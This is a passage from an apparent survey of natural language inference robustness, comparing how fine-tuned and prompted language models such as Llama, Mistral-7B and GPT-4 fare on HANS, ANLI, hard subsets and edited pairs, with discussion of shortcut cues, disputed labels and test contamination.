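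Bowman also criticizes tests built from a model's own errors, such as ANLI. Even a careful human annotator would score zero on a test built from the pairs where that annotator disagrees with the majority label. He concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

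Besides inaccurate citations, he worries that companies that see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist it doesn't, even when they warn about real harms. He also worries that people who underestimate current models will prepare badly for stronger ones.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* accepts part of the criticism. It lists 14 combinations of training and test data that no longer expose a problem, because at least one model scores over 90% on ordinary data and no more than three points lower on the test. But models still make many errors on the revised pairs, ANLI, and two of the three parts of HANS, and the paper concludes that larger models help but are still not robust enough.

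Bowman is right about how to report failures, and the progress on single-word replacements and lexical overlap shows how quickly such reports can become outdated. The reply is right that some failures persisted in much larger models. The revised pairs and HANS support this better than ANLI does, because nobody selected their examples from a model's errors. Even on these tests, a low score shows that a failure persists but not what causes it. WANLI's effect on HANS suggests that training data explain a good part of the failure.

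The models in the reply are now old too, so citing their failures in 2026 without giving the model and date repeats the practice Bowman criticised. *MERGE* (2025) offers more recent evidence from NLI pairs with minimal word replacements. It counts an original pair as solved only if the model labels a given share of its variants correctly. Most models fell below their original accuracy once the required share exceeded about half. Some of the decline at higher thresholds is arithmetic, as with contrast consistency.

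### Which causes each test leaves open

The table applies to models fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI or MNLI. The four middle columns rate each possible cause of a wrong answer, and the last column lists ways a model could reach a right answer without sound inference.

| Test | Cue | Missing skill | Unseen construction | Wrong label | Other explanations for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely for some pairs | Word overlap or a reversed cue |
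| Added phrase | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Having learned to ignore that phrase |
| Antonyms and numbers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | One fixed answer, or a few simple rules |
| HANS | Possible | Possible | Likely | Very unlikely | Training on similar templates |
| MoNLI and *ScoNe* | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | A rule that works only for some uses of "not" |
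| LIT, label changed | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely for some pairs | Always answering "neutral" |
| Expert contrast sets | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | A fault that none of the edits touched |
| Revised premises | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Word overlap or a cue in the premise |
| Revised hypotheses | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | A cue in the hypothesis |
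| ANLI | Possible | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Cues learned from ANLI's training pairs |
| Random premise | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely | Noticing that the sentences share few words |

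## Prompted language models on the same tests

A model fine-tuned on SNLI trains on half a million labelled pairs before the test. A prompted model can't learn the dataset's cues from the three or four worked examples in its prompt, but it may have already trained on SNLI, either in pretraining or in the instruction tuning that turns a base model into a chat model.

Prompting changes what some of the tests measure. Gururangan and colleagues selected the hard subset with a classifier that had learned SNLI's cues, so those pairs are not necessarily harder for a model that never learned them. A prompted model can also fail because it does not pick up what kind of answer is expected, a problem that hardly affects fine-tuned models. *Lost in Inference* gave six base models the possible answers as lettered choices and took the most probable letter as each model's answer. Without examples in the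 prompt, accuracy was poor on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten.

### Mistral-7B with and without a gap

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* has two sets of results for Mistral-7B. In the first, the model scores 46.7% on MNLI, 48.1% on the MNLI hard subset and 50.0% on each part of HANS. It does no worse on the hard subset because it can barely do the task, scoring only about 11 points more on MNLI than a model that always gives the most common label. A fine-tuned model that did better on hard pairs than on ordinary ones would seem to have stopped relying on shortcuts.

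To two decimals, the HANS scores are 50.04%, 50.02% and 50.01%. Each part has 10,000 pairs, so random guessing would typically miss 50% by about half a percentage point. Three scores this close to 50% almost certainly mean that the model gave the same answer nearly every time. That answer may or may not have been "entailment".

The second set of results comes from prompts with eight examples. (The paper doesn't say how many examples the first set used.) Mistral-7B now scores about 68% on SNLI and 60% on MNLI, and some gaps appear:

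| Test | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 63.2 | 4.6 |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 59.9 | 7.9 |
| MNLI hard subset, matched | 55.0 | 4.7 |
| HANS | 56.2 | 3.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 45.6 | 14.1 |
| Single-word replacements | 77.8 | −18.1 |

Mistral-7B's gap on the SNLI hard subset is about half of RoBERTa-large's, and its errors are spread much more evenly. Its score on the easy pairs, calculated from its full and hard scores, is about 70%. This implies that only 38% of its errors fall in the hard subset, compared with 70% for RoBERTa-large. An even spread would put 33% there.

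Wrong labels could explain most of this small gap. If, as in the earlier estimate, 10% of the hard pairs and 1% of the easy ones have wrong labels, and Mistral-7B fails all of them, its easy and hard scores would differ by about 6 points. The actual gap is about 7. Mistral-7B therefore shows almost no sign of following SNLI's hypothesis cues. But it still gets a third of SNLI wrong, so a small gap on this test is weak evidence that a prompted model is good at inference.

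### Larger models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested larger prompted models on their Shortcut Suite, which contains 3,000 MNLI pairs, 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS, and several edited versions of the MNLI pairs. They used four prompts, with or without three MNLI examples and with or without a request to reason step by step. They conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step.

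Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the entailed pairs of HANS, then on the non-entailed pairs, averaged over the three parts. All the Llama models are chat or instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | No examples | With examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70, 37 | 59, 56 | 66, 41 | 71, 38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98, 16 | 92, 24 | 55, 58 | 66, 40 |
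| Llama 2 70B | 69, 43 | 100, 3 | 72, 47 | 75, 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84, 59 | – | 59, 80 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 93, 49 | – | 74, 76 | – |
| GPT-4 | 96, 85 | 94, 88 | 96, 85 | 95, 85 |

For Llama 2, the conclusion is based mainly on the prompts that include examples but no reasoning. With these prompts, accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls from 56% to 24% to 3% as the model grows. Without examples, the 13B model is the worst of the three and the 70B model is the best.

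Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs also rewards any model that happens to favour "neutral". Yuan and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B gives that answer too often on ordinary pairs, while the 13B version gives "entailment" too often. To remove such preferences, take the share of entailed pairs that the model calls entailed and subtract the share of non-entailed pairs that it also calls entailed. If $E$ and $N$ are its accuracies on the two halves in percent, the result is

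$$\text{discrimination} = E - (100 - N) = E + N - 100$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100. With examples but no reasoning, the Llama 2 models score 15, 17 and 3, from smallest to largest. With both examples and reasoning, they score 9, 6 and 28. The 70B model is the worst of the three with the first prompt and the best with the second. The 7B model gets 56% of non-entailed pairs right, but this is not evidence that it resists the shortcut, because it gets only 40% of ordinary MNLI pairs right with the same prompt.

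The two Llama 3 models give better evidence that size can fail to help, because both can do the task to some degree. When prompted without examples or reasoning, the 70B model scores 12 points higher than the 8B model on MNLI, but their discrimination on HANS is almost the same, at 42 and 43. The 70B model gets 97% of non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, compared with 89% for the 8B model. But on constituent pairs such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited", it gets only 11% right, compared with 40% for the 8B model.

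Like the best fine-tuned models, GPT-4 does much better on lexical overlap than on the other two parts. Without examples, it gets 100% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, 80% of the constituent pairs and 74% of the subsequence pairs. Tu and colleagues explained the pattern in fine-tuned models by the kinds of counterexample in MNLI. That explanation works for GPT-4 only if it trained on MNLI. Otherwise, the constituent and subsequence pairs are probably harder for some other reason.

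### Which examples the prompt contains

Which examples a prompt includes can matter more than whether it includes any. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three examples, either from MNLI or from the same test set as the question.

| Examples in the prompt | Entailed | Not entailed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 61 | 26 |
| From MNLI | 94 | 24 | 18 |
| From the same part of HANS | 83 | 61 | 44 |

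The better-matched examples give GPT-3.5 higher accuracy than no examples on seven of the nine shortcut scores, although they write that even these examples leave it worse off. Three suitable examples thus have roughly the same effect on a prompted model as a few hundred extra training pairs had on ESIM. At least some of GPT-3.5's errors on HANS must therefore come from how it understood the task, since three examples can hardly teach it English grammar.

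Reasoning step by step doesn't always prevent the overlap error. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers, Google's Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". GPT-4 gained little from reasoning overall, and its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs fell from 74% to 61%.

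Yuan and colleagues also score the explanations, using an NLI classifier to look for steps that contradict each other. When GPT-4 reasons without examples, it labels every non-entailed lexical-overlap pair correctly, but the classifier finds a contradiction in 89% of its explanations. A sound explanation has to mention both "the actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "the actor encouraged the lawyer", and the classifier may well label those two statements a contradiction, so the score is poor evidence of muddled reasoning.

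### Irrelevant phrases still do damage

Shortcut Suite also repeats the stress tests with added phrases. Without examples, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 85.6% on ordinary pairs to 67.4% when a phrase such as "red is red" appears five times at the start or end of one sentence, and to 54.3% when the hypothesis ends with a phrase containing a negation. GPT-4 also answers "contradiction" more often on the negation version. This is the pattern expected from the old cue, but the models of 2018 did not show it.

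Some of the labels are doubtful, though. Two of the six negation phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", aren't true by definition, so adding them to an entailed hypothesis arguably makes the pair neutral. These phrases appear in a third of the pairs, and a third of the pairs are entailments, so about a ninth of the labels are doubtful. These labels can account for at most 11 of the 31 points that GPT-4 lost.

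Repeated phrases in the premise had little effect on fine-tuned transformers, but they often affect prompted models. Gemini-Pro loses about 20 points when the repeated phrases come at the start of the premise. In one published explanation, the model describes the premise as a series of repetitions of "red is red" and concludes that it has no connection with the hypothesis, overlooking the real sentence at the end. None of the annotation artifacts in SNLI or MNLI would produce this failure of attention to the text.

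### Hypotheses that the model already believes

A model trained on much of the web can also judge a hypothesis without its premise because it memorized the fact in training. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used the Levy/Holt dataset, where both sentences in a pair describe the same two things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

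The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the premise should no longer support the hypothesis. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" if it had already called the hypothesis true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. In a manual check, about 10% of the new premises still entailed their hypotheses. If those cases are spread evenly, they make the ratios slightly too small.

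The same tendency leads models to reject valid inferences. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if the country and the food are changed. But when the researchers inserted other common names, the share of entailments recognised fell from 92% to 55% for GPT-3.5, from 68% to 54% for LLaMA and from 76% to 52% for PaLM. The oddness of sentences such as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" may explain part of the drop. However, rare names did less harm than common ones in all three models, which suggests that what a model learned about a name in training interferes with the inference.

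McKenna and colleagues also divided the original pairs by whether the model's belief matched the correct label. This split is like the easy and hard subsets, except that the tested model is the premise-blind classifier. The scores measure how well a model separates entailed pairs from the rest, from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

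| Model | Belief right | Belief wrong | Belief right, no names | Belief wrong, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

On pairs where a model's own beliefs point to the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 do little better than guessing. PaLM, the largest model, does best on these pairs, but this is weak evidence about scale because the study includes only one size from each family, and each model is tested on a different subset, chosen according to its beliefs. LLaMA and PaLM had no instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce the problem.

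*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this bias with the success of hypothesis-only classifiers and notes that the effects are similar but the causes differ. The bias comes from facts learned in pretraining, while the classifiers rely on artifacts in a labelled dataset. Tests built on SNLI will mostly miss the bias, because a model can't have learned whether a sentence like "The firetruck was towed" is true. The same problem affects HANS, whose sentences are about unnamed doctors and actors. A prompted model could therefore do well on all these tests and still answer questions about real people and places from what it learned in pretraining rather than from the premise.

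McKenna and colleagues found another cue that, like word overlap, depends on both sentences. With the names masked, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's phrase was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's phrase. The cue often gives the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprint" entails "run".

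### Size and disputed labels

*Lost in Inference* comes closer to isolating the effect of size, because the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 trained on the same amount of text. With examples in the prompt, accuracy rises with size on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and round 3 of ANLI. No model exceeds 70% on ANLI, though the larger ones do far better there than fine-tuned BERT. The researchers also trained an 8B and a 70B model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The 8B model never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS, while the 70B model soon outperformed it on most of the datasets.

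Accuracy across all 30,000 HANS pairs can rise while accuracy on the non-entailed half falls, which may explain why the HANS result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. When the Llama 3 models in Shortcut Suite reason step by step, the 70B version has higher overall HANS accuracy than the 8B version (75% versus 69%) but lower accuracy on non-entailed pairs (76% versus 80%). The studies also differ in whether they use base or chat models and in how they collect answers.

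The disagreement persists for prompted models, even within a single test. On the same non-entailed pairs, Llama 2 70B scores 3% with plain examples and 53% when the examples include reasoning. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about prompted models by rewriting the prompt, just as they could about fine-tuned models by choosing HANS or LIT.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so these scores don't measure how well the reasoning models of 2026 perform. Those models reason at length before they answer. Reasoning before answering helped Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B here but barely changed GPT-4's results. To find out whether the weakness remains, researchers would need to test the newer models on the same pairs and report scores separately for the two halves of HANS.

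Many of the remaining errors on ordinary pairs may be reasonable answers. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The official label is neutral, but the model and 66 of 100 people chose entailment. The two sentences share many words, so a researcher who trusted the label could easily blame the model's answer on the overlap shortcut.

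Those 100 judgments come from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 per pair for about 1,500 pairs from each dataset. The majority label differed from the official label on 32% of its MNLI pairs and 25% of its SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy under both sets of labels.

| Llama 3.1 | MNLI, official | MNLI, majority | SNLI, official | SNLI, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
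| 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

On the MNLI pairs, the gain from 8B to 70B is 8 points with the official labels and 17 with the majority labels, so the official labels hid half of the improvement. On the SNLI pairs, the majority labels reduce the gain from 5 points to 3. Larger models do better in every column, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on whose labels count as correct. (These pairs are much harder than average, so the figures don't describe either dataset as a whole.)

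### Test pairs in the training data

Anyone can download SNLI, HANS, ANLI, the revised pairs and the MNLI development sets with their labels, so a model's pretraining text may include them. Instruction tuning can expose a model to NLI data more directly, since some collections of instruction data contain NLI training sets. According to its release information, Mistral-7B's instruction data left out the standard collections of this kind, but that doesn't show whether its pretraining text included NLI data.

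*Lost in Inference* checked for such contamination in the training data of its own 8B and 70B models. For each test pair, it measured the share of tokens that belong to a run of eight also found in the training data. It then subtracted accuracy on the apparently clean pairs from accuracy on the full test. A positive difference would suggest that leaked pairs had inflated the score. The check flagged hardly any HANS pairs, many SNLI and MNLI pairs and almost all ANLI pairs. There was virtually no inflation, apart from an erratic rise on ANLI when very few clean pairs were left. The researchers suspect that most matches are premises, which were taken from public text.

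This is reassuring about those two models but less so about others. The 8B model was at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS, so it had no inflated scores to detect. Most entailed SNLI hypotheses are shorter than eight tokens, so the check could find the caption and miss the hypothesis. The training data of the released Llama, Mistral and GPT models may also contain pairs that the checked data did not.

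Contamination would not affect every test in the same direction. Let $A$, $H$ and $R$ be a model's accuracy on ordinary, hard and revised pairs when it remembers none of them. If it then memorises the labels of a share $m$ of the ordinary pairs, spread evenly over the easy and hard subsets, the two gaps become

$$\text{gap on hard pairs} = (1-m)(A-H)$$

$$\text{gap on revised pairs} = (A-R) + m(1-A)$$

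With $A$ = 80%, $H$ = $R$ = 70% and half the labels memorised, the gap on hard pairs shrinks from 10 points to 5, while the gap on revised pairs grows from 10 to 20. The same leak would make the model seem to rely less on shortcuts when tested on hard pairs and more when tested on revised pairs. The gap on revised pairs would be even wider if the model recognised a revised pair and repeated the original label.

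The risk that a model has memorised the test pairs is greatest for the SNLI hard subset, because every pair in it comes from an old public test set. HANS has also been public since 2019, but researchers can easily write new templates, and memorising the old pairs would not help a model with those. For MNLI, the original hard subset is safer than the version rebuilt from the validation sets, because the original's labels have stayed hidden.
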